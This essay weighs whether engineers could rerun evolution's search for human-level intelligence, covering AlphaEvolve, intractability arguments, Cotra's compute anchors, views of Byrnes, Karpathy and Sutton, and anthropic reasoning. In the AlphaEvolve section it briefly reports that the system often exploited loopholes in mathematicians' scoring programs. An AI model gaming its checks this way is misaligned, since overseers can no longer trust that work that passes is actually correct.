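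Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) gains much more by replacing random edits with suggestions from a language model. The model is given some earlier programs and their scores, and writes a new program meant to improve on them. An automatic test scores the new program, and a database keeps the better ones along with some that are merely different. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method had needed 49 since 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of cases and beat it in about a fifth.

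The number of attempts has also fallen. DeepMind's earlier system FunSearch (2023) typically needed millions of suggestions from its language model, while AlphaEvolve needed thousands. Later in 2025, Sakana AI reported that its ShinkaEvolve needed only about 150 to beat AlphaEvolve's result on one problem, fitting 26 circles into a square. The comparison is inexact because some of the problems differed and the newer models do more computation for each suggestion, but it suggests that a better source of mutations can reduce the number of trials by several orders of magnitude.

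But a search in which a language model suggests the changes is no longer blind evolution. Biologists call mutations random because the chance that one occurs doesn't depend on whether it would help. A language model favors changes that are likely to help, because it has learned from human code and mathematics which changes tend to work, and it can read a description of the problem. It supplies the knowledge of similarities between mutations that Shulman and Bostrom said natural selection lacks.

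The knowledge AlphaEvolve relies on comes from human work, so its success is only weak support for the claim that engineers could rerun evolution's search with little computation. But engineers can reuse that work with almost no effort, and this saving supports the view that they can solve the problem by some method.

AlphaEvolve also needs an automatic test. When Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried it on 67 mathematical problems in 2025, it often exploited loopholes in their scoring programs. They could fix the loopholes because they knew what counted as a correct answer. With general intelligence, engineers would have to notice when a candidate passed the tests without having the ability being tested, which is harder.

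### Advantages that evolution had

Evolution tested a huge number of animals at the same time. Cotra's FLOP total already includes them all, but this parallelism affects how long a rerun would take. Fitting the 6 million years since humans split from chimpanzees into one year would mean running each 30-year life in under three minutes. More computers would allow more lives in each generation but wouldn't make a generation shorter, so engineers would have to use faster simulations, shorter tests or fewer generations.

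The more serious objection is Baum's point that the genome's organisation may have made later improvements easier to find. He argued that evolution couldn't have relied on brute force, because far too few creatures have existed to try more than a minute fraction of possible genomes. (Shulman and Bostrom add that he didn't allow for evolution having many planets to try on.)

In 1995 Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring switched on a gene called *eyeless* in parts of the fruit fly where it is normally inactive, and eyes grew on the legs, wings and antennae. The gene starts the whole process of building an eye, so a single change can move or copy an entire organ. A random change to ordinary computer code almost never does anything so orderly. An engineer who starts with a poor encoding might therefore need far more trials than evolution did.

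Sex also made evolution's search more efficient. When selection is weak, the equations for a sexually reproducing population match those of multiplicative weights, a learning algorithm that computer scientists consider powerful. The list of inefficiencies therefore somewhat understates how well natural selection searches. Engineers can easily copy sex in a program, but they have no comparable way to copy the genome's encoding. The best substitute so far is human code, which AlphaEvolve uses.

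### Is learning to be human intractable?

Some cognitive scientists think the search is too hard for any method that learns from data. Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that creating human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and that AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

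They imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and draw as many examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them. She has to find a program, within a fixed length limit, that chooses human-like behaviour in new situations. The program only has to beat random guessing by more than a negligible amount.

Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no method can reliably do this in polynomial time, unless computer scientists are wrong in a widely held belief about which problems are hard. They show that such a method could be used to solve another learning problem already known to be NP-hard. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any of them. Faster computers would barely help the engineer, because the work grows too quickly with the size of the situations.

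A natural reply is that evolution produced human brains. An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020), examines theories that say thinking is easy because evolution gave us good shortcuts or specialised modules. It shows that choosing the right shortcuts is itself intractable, so these theories only move the difficulty from the brain to evolution. It also argues that treating evolution as random and imperfect doesn't help, because no random search can reliably solve the problem in polynomial time either.

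A theorem of this kind rules out any single method that succeeds reliably, meaning in every case, but evolution only had to succeed in one. The theorem doesn't establish whether human cognition is one of the easier cases, evolution was lucky, or evolution spent an exponential amount of effort on a problem small enough for that to be feasible. If human cognition is an easier case, engineers may be able to learn it too. The 2020 paper also found one kind of mind that is tractable to evolve, a general-purpose problem-solver, though such a mind then has to do the hard work itself whenever it thinks.

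Michael Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) identifies a more specific flaw. The introduction of the paper it criticises describes examples of human behaviour, but the proof in that paper's appendix allows the examples to come from any source that a computer can sample in polynomial time. Some of those sources are impossible to learn from efficiently, and the proof does not show that human behaviour is one of them.

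The difference matters because ordinary machine learning often succeeds on problems whose general form is intractable. No efficient method can learn every possible way of sorting images into two groups, but a program can tell cats from dogs with little computation because photographs of them have a great deal of structure. Human behaviour is also structured, since people speak in grammatical sentences and mostly repeat their daily routines. A learning method may also favour simple explanations that happen to suit the data. A 2024 summary of the theorem in Neerlandistiek includes the condition "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and practical learning systems constantly make such assumptions.

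Guerzhoy doubts that anyone can repair this sort of proof. Repairing it would require defining human-like behaviour exactly, dealing with the particular biases of the learning system, and explaining why language models trained on human text already predict it far better than chance. He doesn't claim to have proved that human-level AI is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown it to be inevitable.

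## Whether training an AI resembles evolution or a lifetime of learning

A person who can do mathematics is the product of natural selection, which shaped the genome over hundreds of millions of years, and of a couple of decades of learning. Anyone who uses biology to estimate how much computation it takes to train an AI has to decide which of these two processes training resembles, and the amounts of computation they involve differ by about 17 orders of magnitude.

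### Three processes and what they cost

With Cotra's central estimate for the brain, the computation in one childhood is:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

A billion seconds is about 32 years, which is long for a childhood. The brain's speed is the least certain input. Published estimates between 10^12 and 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s would put the total between 10^21 and 7 × 10^30 FLOP. *Forecasting*, part of a textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, illustrates the calculation with 86 billion neurons that each perform 1,000 operations a second, which comes to about 9 × 10^22 FLOP over 32 years.

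Cotra called her version the lifetime anchor and gave it a median of 10^28 FLOP, ten thousand times the simple product. She raised the figure partly because the machines people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts.

The third candidate is the genome, a set of instructions that takes up less than a gigabyte. In her genome anchor, Cotra imagines a model that does as much computation per second as a brain but has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes. Engineers would tune those parameters with gradients rather than random mutation, as evolution did. Her median estimate for the training computation is 10^33 FLOP, a billion times what a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would do during childhood. The estimate is high because engineers might have to let each model learn and act for a long time before they could tell whether a change to its parameters had helped.

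Cotra gave most of her weight to a fourth approach, which doesn't correspond to any biological process. She used machine learning results to estimate how much training a network about as powerful as the brain would need. The estimate depends on how long the network must run before it gets feedback on its performance.

| What training resembles | FLOP | Compared with Grok 4 | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
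| One childhood, unadjusted | 10^24 | one five-hundredth | none |
| One childhood, adjusted (lifetime anchor) | 10^28 | 20 times | 5% |
| Training a brain-sized network | 10^32 to 10^37 | 200,000 to 20 billion times | 65% |
| Tuning a genome (genome anchor) | 10^33 | 2 million times | 10% |
| All of evolution | 10^41 | 200 trillion times | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all these figures are much too low.

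The first and last rows measure different things. The figure for a childhood is the computation a person needs to learn when they already have the right learning system, while evolution's total includes the search that found that system. An engineer who could copy a newborn's brain might need only 10^24 FLOP to train it, but we can't infer from that figure how much research and computing it would take to find out how a newborn's brain works.

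### What fits in a genome

The human genome has 3 billion letters and takes up about 750 megabytes at two bits per letter. In the October 2025 podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Dwarkesh Patel gives its size as three gigabytes, which is what it would take up at one byte per letter.

Neither figure is large enough to hold a wiring diagram. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has more than 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list of where every connection goes, without its strength, would fill about 450 terabytes, or 600,000 genomes.

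Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, uses a similar comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He later added a correction, which is that a very short rule can describe 100 trillion connections if they form a regular grid. A genome can't list the connections of an arbitrary large brain, but it can hold rules for growing an orderly one. Tiny animals hardly face this limit, since a list of the roughly 7,500 connections in *C. elegans* would fit into 8 kilobytes and the worm's genome holds about 25 megabytes.

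The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. He argued in 2019 that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. Spiders hatch ready to hunt, for example, and related species of deer mouse dig burrows of different shapes even when raised in a laboratory without ever seeing a burrow. He also argued that animals learn quickly because their brains start out with wiring that suits the task. In 2024 he and three colleagues compressed the connections of trained neural networks by several orders of magnitude, then rebuilt the networks from the compressed version. Some of the rebuilt networks performed nearly as well as the originals before any further training, so a heavily compressed description can preserve quite a lot of ability.

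His case is strongest for behaviour that a whole species shares and has needed for a very long time. No newborn knows algebra, and people haven't used it long enough for selection to have built it in. Evolution could instead provide a brain able to learn algebra. Such a brain probably needs more than a learning algorithm. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* suggests that evolution also built many specialised cost functions, measures of error that train different parts of the cortex to learn what the animal needs. It describes Byrnes's similar division of the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem.

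A short set of instructions can be very hard to find, so the shortness of the genome does not mean that intelligence must be easy to build, though it is sometimes taken as a sign of this. The five-line program's 100 ones, for example, are very hard to find when there is no partial credit.

### Who writes the learning algorithm

People who compare AI training with evolution usually point out that gradient descent and natural selection are both automatic searches that shape another algorithm. Byrnes thinks that AGI is unlikely to come about in the way this comparison suggests, and matches the stages differently:

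| Human intelligence | AI |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code for training and running the model |
| Learning during a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained model |

Evolution doesn't appear in this table because engineers take over its job. On this view, within-lifetime learning is the right comparison for training.

Byrnes expects automatic searches to help with details such as the number of layers in a network, but he thinks a search is unlikely to invent the whole learning algorithm while the programmers have no idea how it works. Automatic search suits programs that are quick to run but far too complicated for a person to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, work by fairly simple principles but can take weeks to run on a supercomputer.

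Learning algorithms are hard to evolve because they are so slow to test. If each test took a childhood's worth of computation, Grok 4's training compute would be enough for only 500 tests. If each test showed only whether a candidate was in the better half, the 500 tests would yield at most 500 bits of information, about as much as a short sentence of text. Engineers who studied the results and formed hypotheses could learn far more from the same tests.

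Byrnes also expects an evolved algorithm to run slowly. A neural network mostly multiplies large grids of numbers. If the algorithm needs to sort a list and the programmers didn't know that, training has to build a sorting method out of those multiplications, and that method uses far more computation than ordinary sorting code.

The history of the field mostly supports Byrnes. People invented nearly all the learning methods in common use, including the transformer. When he wrote his post, he knew of no search for whole learning algorithms that had produced state-of-the-art results, but there has been progress since. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team reported that an automatic search had found a reinforcement learning rule that beat hand-designed rules on Atari games. People had designed the framework for the search, so this was still far from evolving a brain, but the search determined more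 of the algorithm than a few settings.

Byrnes thought the weakest part of his case was the possibility that a search would produce a system that had a great deal of knowledge and could keep learning by itself. He argued that evolution never produced such a system, because a genome has almost no room for knowledge. He also saw a difficulty for AI, because training a model to answer questions about a textbook gives it little reason to learn how to read one if it already knows what the book says.

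### Pre-training as "crappy evolution"

Some researchers think language models have gone much of the way towards this combination. Their training begins with pre-training, a long stage in which the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, calls pre-training "crappy evolution".

Karpathy told Patel that a zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, so it can't have learned this from experience. Nobody knows how to run the evolutionary process that gave it this ability, so companies instead train networks to imitate what people have put on the internet, which gives them a starting point for other kinds of learning. Karpathy says engineers are building "ghosts" rather than animals, because these systems begin as imitations of human documents.

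Patel objected that evolution gives us a way to acquire knowledge, whereas pre-training gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that during pre-training the network picks up facts and also develops general methods for solving problems. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the methods, because he suspects that models rely too heavily on what they remember.

The best evidence for his reply is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a new task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Nobody wrote the procedure it uses; training produced it, as evolution produced a child's ability to learn. Karpathy thinks the procedure may amount to a small version of gradient descent inside the network. This is close to what Byrnes considered unlikely. He accepted that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could learn in this limited way, but doubted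 that this was enough for AGI.

Patel tried to measure the difference between learning in training and learning from a prompt. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and its parameters can hold only about 0.07 bits per token. When it reads a prompt, it stores about 320 kilobytes of working memory per token, 35 million times as much. This fits Karpathy's description of the parameters as a hazy memory and the prompt as a working memory. But the comparison doesn't measure how much the model learns. A token from Llama 3's vocabulary carries at most about 17 bits, so nearly all of the 320 kilobytes must be a reworking of what the model already had.

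If Karpathy is right, pre-training does part of what evolution does and part of what childhood learning does, so neither estimate applies directly. Zador suggested something similar in 2019. He thought people could just as well call neural network training "supervised evolution", since evolution supplies so much of what an animal can do.

### Sutton's squirrels

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks that language models learn in the wrong way. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, he says that they mimic people who have a model of the world without having one themselves, and that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

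Sutton thinks real learning means trying things and seeing what happens. An infant waves its arms, and nobody can give it examples of which muscles to move. Animals learn by prediction and trial and error, and as Sutton puts it, "squirrels don't go to school". He thinks understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

Patel answered with an argument from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, and no one could work them all out alone, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but called this "a small thing on top" of trial and error and prediction.

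He is probably right about infants' arms. But human-level AI has to match people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including many that no squirrel can do. The squirrel is also an awkward example for anyone who hopes to build AI without repeating what evolution did. The squirrel and human lineages split less than 100 million years ago, so if a squirrel is most of the way to a person, most of the evolution needed to produce a person had happened by then. Karpathy makes the related point that much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing, because evolution has already built so much into it.

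By 2026 Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. His "bitter lesson" is that methods that use more computation eventually beat those that rely on human knowledge. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says language models are a good example of this because the internet let companies train them with enormous amounts of computation, but also a bad example because the internet is finite. His main complaint is that a model's parameters stop changing once people start using it. He doesn't object to prior knowledge, which he says should work together with learning. Javed adds that the systems they want to build would encounter human culture as part of their experience.

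Sutton and Javed's plan is close to what Byrnes expects. They want to write the learning algorithm themselves and let the agent learn for as long as it runs. One part of the plan, continual backprop, keeps adding units with random connections to a network so that the network doesn't lose its ability to learn. According to a summary in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes still argues that language models aren't AGI and that attention to their "book smarts" leads people to overlook large gaps in how well they plan and carry out long tasks on their own.

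Sutton also points out that engineers can copy a trained system and let the copy keep learning, an advantage that neither evolution nor a child has. Every child has to start learning from the beginning, but an AI has no genomic bottleneck, so one version can pass on everything it has learned to the next. A series of models could therefore build up knowledge over many generations, as evolution builds up changes to the genome, while each model learns in detail, as a child does.

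### Comparing language models with children

Several years ago, the computation used to train language models passed what a brain does in a childhood, which is about 10^24 FLOP if the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s. GPT-3 took about a third of that amount to train, or 3 × 10^23 FLOP. PaLM took 2.5 times the childhood amount in 2022, and Grok 4 took 500 times. PaLM clearly wasn't human-level, so 10^24 FLOP wasn't enough with the methods of 2022. Either its learning methods were worse than the brain's, or the brain does more than 10^15 FLOP/s. PaLM isn't evidence against Cotra's adjusted figure of 10^28 FLOP, which is still 20 times the size of Grok 4's training run.

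The gap in text is much larger. Suppose a child hears 20,000 words a day. By age 18, she has heard about 130 million. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is more than 80,000 times as many.

A child also sees, hears and touches things. If her senses take in 10^8 bits a second for 16 hours a day, she receives about 4 × 10^16 bits by age 18. Llama 3's training text contains less than 3 × 10^14 bits, so by this measure the child receives over 100 times as much data. But most of the sensory data is repetitive, and children blind from birth still learn to talk and reason, so sensory data probably explains only part of the child's advantage.

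Some of the rest must come from evolution. Chimpanzees raised in human homes heard plenty of speech and never learned to talk. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, which would fit in less than 10 megabytes, and in some longer stretches found in only one of the two. Most of these differences probably have nothing to do with the brain. So a small amount of genetic information, together with a larger brain, greatly changes what an animal can learn from the same surroundings.

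This supports part of each position. Karpathy can argue that language models need so much text because they lack what evolution gave the child. But if what they lack is a few megabytes of better learning instructions, trillions of words are a very roundabout substitute. In that case, someone may eventually write the instructions directly, as Byrnes expects, though nobody knows how hard they are to find.

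### Text as an inheritance from evolution

Evolved minds wrote nearly all of the text that the first large language models learned from. It contains their discoveries, their arguments and many examples of people working through problems. The brains of everyone who has ever lived performed about 10^35 FLOP, 200 million times the training compute of Grok 4. Only a small part of that computation produced anything that people wrote down, but companies that train models don't have to repeat any of it.

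Children benefit from the same inheritance. Sutton and his interviewers at Sequoia Capital agreed that the human brain has changed little in 10,000 years, while people have accumulated vast knowledge. Byrnes argues that early humans had trouble starting this process because they had no reason to share ideas if nobody listened, or to listen if nobody shared any. AI developers don't face that problem. But a child also inherits a brain that evolved to learn from culture, while a language model starts with random parameters.

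The success of language models is therefore good evidence that engineers can produce many human abilities with a tiny fraction of evolution's computation if they have human text. This supports the argument from problem difficulty. As with AlphaEvolve, we can learn very little from it about how much computation it would take to repeat evolution's search, because a rerun would have to produce minds in a world without writing.

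A system that became generally capable without learning from people would be better evidence. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached a superhuman level at chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. But its programmers gave it the rules, and it trained separately for each game. Nobody has done the same for the open-ended range of problems people deal with. If Sutton and Javed manage it, a childhood will look like a much better guide than evolution to how much computation training needs. Even then, people would have designed the learning algorithm, so the result wouldn't show that a blind search could find one.

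## Why our own existence does not show that intelligence evolves easily

Our existence proves that a blind search found human-level intelligence once, but that is not enough to support the evolutionary argument. If another search of the same kind would almost certainly fail, the success on Earth is no reason to expect engineers to succeed, and 10^41 FLOP is only the amount of computation that one very lucky attempt used.

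Shulman and Bostrom compare two scenarios: Non-hard Intelligence, in which most planets with life produce creatures like us, and Hard Intelligence, in which only one in 10^1000 does. In both, every civilisation that looks into its past will find that evolution produced it, because planets where intelligence failed to evolve have nobody to look.

Inferring from our own existence that intelligence evolves easily ignores an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some circumstances contain anyone to observe them. Evolved observers will find that intelligence arose on their own planet even if it arises on very few planets.

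Most products of evolution don't raise this problem. Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use. The fact that both evolved on Earth doesn't show that they are about equally hard to produce, because people could have lived on a planet without sonar. Suppose we think it equally likely that sonar evolves on 1% of planets with civilisations and that it evolves on all of them. Finding it on Earth makes the second theory 100 times as likely as the first. We can't do the same calculation for intelligence, because every planet with a civilisation has it, however rarely it evolves.

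If intelligence is hard to evolve, an engineer would have to rerun evolution on about 10^1000 planets, on average, to produce it. Even reducing that work by 25 orders of magnitude would make no noticeable difference.

### Could we have observed anything else?

An observation can be evidence even if we couldn't have observed anything else, though people often object that it can't. The philosopher Teruji Thomas gives an example in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Sarah fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes, so she catches only fish longer than six inches. Normally, her catch gives her little or no evidence about smaller fish. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in this pond, the big holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish. She couldn't have caught a small fish in either case, so that can't be what makes her catch uninformative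 in the normal case. She has to ask how probable all her evidence is on each theory about the pond.

We know that we exist and that our planet produced intelligence. Once we take our existence as given, the second fact is no further evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because it follows from the first. But our existence may itself be more probable if intelligence evolves easily. The two best-known philosophical positions on this question give opposite answers.

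### God's Coin Toss

The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were a random member of the set of all observers in your reference class. Your reference class is the group you count yourself as part of, such as humans or intelligent beings. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is the rule that you should treat your own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers like you exist.

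Shulman and Bostrom use an example called God's Coin Toss to show how the two rules differ. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. On tails he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing all this but not your room number. Later you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads, before and after you learn this?

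Under SSA, waking up in a room gives you no evidence, since everyone in your reference class wakes up in a room whichever way the coin fell. Heads starts at 1/2. The room number is evidence, because everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails:

probability of heads = (1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101

Under SIA, you multiply the probability of each outcome by the number of people in your situation, then rescale so the results add up to 1. Before you learn your room number, heads gets 1/2 × 10 = 5 and tails gets 1/2 × 1,000 = 500, so the probability of heads is 5/505, or 1/101. After you learn it, only ten people are in your situation either way, so each outcome gets 5 and the odds are even.

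| Rule | Probability of heads before you learn the room number | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Under both rules, learning the room number multiplies the odds of heads by 100. The rules differ only in the odds they assign before the room number is known. Each rule gives an even chance of heads, the natural answer for a fair coin, either before or after the number is known, and an answer that seems strange at the other point.

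SSA's answers also depend on the reference class. If the class contains only people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms, the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Under SIA, the choice of class makes no difference, because a wider class gives more weight to worlds with many observers but makes people in your exact situation a smaller part of the class, and the two effects cancel.

### Easy and hard evolution under each rule

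If the reference class is intelligent beings that evolved, all of its members come from planets where intelligence evolved, whether that is hard or easy. Under SSA, our existence therefore favors neither scenario, and anyone who already thought Hard Intelligence likely can go on thinking so.

That neutrality depends on two assumptions. One is that the universe is enormous. Suppose it contained only 10^24 planets, a rough guess for the part that we can see. If Hard Intelligence were true, the chance that intelligence would evolve on even one of them would be at most 10^-976, so our existence would refute the hypothesis. The objection therefore works only if the universe has more than about 10^1000 planets. Many cosmologists take an infinite universe seriously, so this assumption isn't far-fetched, but anyone who is unsure of it should consider Hard Intelligence less likely. Suppose someone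 gives even odds to a universe that large and, independently, even odds to Hard Intelligence. Our existence rules out the combination of Hard Intelligence and a small universe, so the probability of Hard Intelligence falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

The other assumption is that the reference class excludes animals. If it included them, and animals were common whether or not intelligence evolves easily, SSA would favour easy evolution by a factor of roughly 10^1000. This is because, if intelligence is hard to evolve, nearly every member of the class would be an animal on a planet without people, so you would be extremely unlikely to find yourself a person. Excluding worms seems reasonable, since a worm can't wonder how it evolved, but there is no agreed rule for where to draw the line.

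SIA requires no such choice. Non-hard Intelligence implies about 10^1000 times as many planets with people like us, so SIA multiplies its odds relative to Hard Intelligence by the same factor. Shulman and Bostrom point out how little other evidence could matter after that. Even if all the evidence from biology made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as Non-hard Intelligence, a follower of SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't hard to evolve.

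The effect is also large for less extreme hypotheses. Someone might be 99% sure that only one planet with life in a million produces intelligence, and give the remaining 1% to the view that nearly all do. SIA would change those odds to about 10,000 to 1 in favour of the second view.

Many people are suspicious of SIA because it lets a person reach these conclusions without studying any biology. Shulman and Bostrom accept that some will find it objectionable.

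### Complications for SIA

SIA favours hypotheses that imply more observers in our situation, not necessarily more intelligent species. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, there would be more civilisations but fewer that arrived as late as ours. SIA therefore seems to favour an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence typically takes several billion years to evolve and does so on many living planets but not all.

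The absence of any sign of other intelligent life is a bigger puzzle. If intelligent life were common, some of it might have colonised the Earth before humans evolved, or at least become visible to us. Something must have prevented this, which researchers call the Great Filter. The obvious candidate is that intelligence rarely evolves, but SIA favours explanations in which civilisations are common and something stops them later. For example, travel between stars may be impossible, or nearly all civilisations may destroy themselves. If you start by giving this kind of explanation only a 0.1% chance, but it implies a billion times as many civilisations like ours, SIA raises its odds to about a million to one.

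If we see no signs of aliens because space travel is too hard, intelligence could still evolve easily, but this explanation may count against some kinds of AI. Katja Grace has argued that very powerful AI should be good at overcoming obstacles to space travel. If no civilization has overcome them, perhaps none has built AI that powerful.

Shulman and Bostrom think the simulation argument may make Grace's point moot. If computer simulations of brains can be conscious, advanced civilisations might run so many that simulated people with our experiences vastly outnumber unsimulated ones. SIA turns even a small credence in this possibility into near-certainty that we are in a simulation. We then can't assume that the old, empty galaxy we see is the real one. The possibility also counts in favour of AI being feasible, since advanced AI would make it easier to create huge simulated populations.

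However, it limits how easy SIA can show the evolution of intelligence to be. The number of simulated people depends on how much of the available matter civilisations turn into computers. One civilisation that spreads through its galaxy might use nearly all the matter there, in which case more civilisations would add few observers. SIA would then count little against the possibility that intelligence evolves on as few as one in billions of planets with life, so even someone who accepts SIA can't assume that one rerun of Earth's history would be enough to produce intelligence.

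SIA also runs into problems with infinite worlds. If you give any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like you, SIA implies you should be certain that you live in one. And if the world is infinite, both scenarios contain infinitely many people like us, so comparing the totals no longer yields a factor of 10^1000. We could restore the factor by comparing the number of civilisations in equal volumes of space, but that requires a rule that isn't part of SIA.

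### How supporters defend it

Shulman's slides include a case in which SIA's reasoning is clearly right. A radio host tosses a coin and calls one number from the telephone directory on heads, or 100 numbers on tails. If your phone rings, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. But you were already in the directory and might not have been called. Our own existence is different, because we did not exist beforehand as possible people who might or might not be created.

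In *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, Thomas (2021) criticises a similar story in which the universe draws its inhabitants at random from a stock of possible people. He argues that even if this story were true, I might be able to know that I exist without needing any evidence, in which case my existence would not be evidence for a larger population.

Another argument for SIA is based on betting. Suppose everyone in God's Coin Toss bets a dollar on tails, at even odds, before learning their room number. If the coin lands heads, ten people lose a dollar each, and if it lands tails, a thousand people win a dollar each. A group that wants to maximise its total winnings should therefore bet as SIA recommends. But if its members care about their average winnings, the bet is fair, which fits SSA. The argument seems to depend as much on what the bettors want as on what they should believe.

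The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a better defence of SIA in *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), arguing that the alternative, SSA, is worse. He starts from the best-known objection to SIA, the Presumptuous Philosopher. In it, scientists are evenly divided between two theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells them not to bother with an experiment to decide between the theories, because SIA already makes the larger universe a trillion times as likely. Carlsmith thinks we should consider accepting this conclusion, since SSA has consequences at least as strange.

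SSA can make people confident about the result of a fair coin toss that hasn't happened yet. In a variant of God's Coin Toss, God first creates the ten people and tells them their room numbers. He will toss the coin tomorrow, and if it lands tails he will create 990 more people. Under SSA, if the reference class includes the people who might come later, the first ten should be 99% sure that the coin will land heads. Under SIA, they should give heads an even chance.

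The same reasoning leads to the Doomsday Argument, which holds that humanity will probably die out soon. In Thomas's version, humanity has an even chance of ending after 100 billion people or after 100 quadrillion. You then learn that you are the 70 billionth person. Under SSA, this makes the early end a million times as likely as the late one, however good the evidence was that the chances were equal. SIA exactly cancels this shift, so the two remain equally likely.

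Carlsmith also objects that, under SSA, it can matter whether someone killed an observer you know you're not or never created that observer. SSA also implies that someone who firmly intends to create a huge population unless a rolling boulder misses a puppy should expect the boulder to miss. His other objection is that nobody has explained what makes one reference class the right one. This matters most here, because SSA's result for our two scenarios can change by a factor of 10^1000 if we include animals in the reference class.

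Carlsmith's case against SSA is strong, but it does less to show that SIA is true. He allows that a better theory might replace both, and he thinks SIA's problems with infinity leave its real-world implications unclear. It would be rash to treat the factor of 10^1000 as settled just because SSA has problems.

### Ordinary conditioning

Some writers think we can do without special rules and should condition on our evidence as we would on any other subject, by asking how probable it is on each hypothesis. The philosopher Dennis Dieks, for instance, argues in *Reasoning about the future* (2007) that we don't need to revise our ordinary probability judgements when we notice our place in history, because those judgements already take it into account.

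Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that the puzzles arise whenever we don't know how a sample reached us, whether or not observers are involved. He recreates them with coloured balls and wolves. Suppose a forest contains one pack of wolves, which is equally likely to have five members or ten. If someone was always going to show you a wolf, seeing it doesn't help you guess the size of the pack. But if the forest contains one pack of each size and you spot a wolf at random, the chance that it belongs to the larger pack is 10/15, or two-thirds.

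Only one of Shulman and Bostrom's scenarios can be true, so our situation resembles the forest with one pack. But we also need to know whether the sighting was guaranteed. A hiker who might easily have met no wolves should take a sighting as evidence for the larger pack. SSA treats our existence as a sighting that was bound to happen, while SIA treats it as one that might not have happened. Burock is right that the problem is the missing account of how the sample was drawn. But we can't do the calculation without one, and nobody knows which account is right when the sample is our own existence.

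The disagreement reappears as soon as we try to write down the evidence. In a large enough universe, each of these descriptions is true of us:

| Evidence | Probability if intelligence is non-hard | Probability if it is hard | Support for non-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence evolved on some planet | about 1 | about 1 | none |
| Intelligence evolved on this particular planet | more than 1/2 | 10^-1000 | a factor of about 10^1000 |
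| Intelligence evolved on the planet where we, as intelligent beings, find ourselves | 1 | 1 | none |

Every number in the table is an ordinary conditional probability. The usual advice is to use the most specific evidence available, which suggests using the middle row. But we can point to "this particular planet" only because it produced us.

An argument by Thomas would support the middle row, though it is about the risk of catastrophes. Some researchers claim that we underestimate such risks because nobody can find a fatal catastrophe in their own past, a problem they call the anthropic shadow. Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on an Earth where supervolcanoes sometimes erupt and might wipe out all life, and Jill, who lives on a Mars that faces no such danger. Jill would have existed whatever happened on Earth, so she can treat Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare.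 Jack knows the same history, and differs only in knowing that he is Jack rather than Jill. Thomas sees no reason why that should affect anyone's estimate of the risk, so he concludes that Jack should agree with Jill.

We can try the same reasoning with intelligence by imagining Martians who have watched the Earth since life began, and who would have existed whether or not intelligence evolved here. When they saw it evolve, they would have had overwhelming evidence against Hard Intelligence. If we know everything they know, perhaps we should agree with them.

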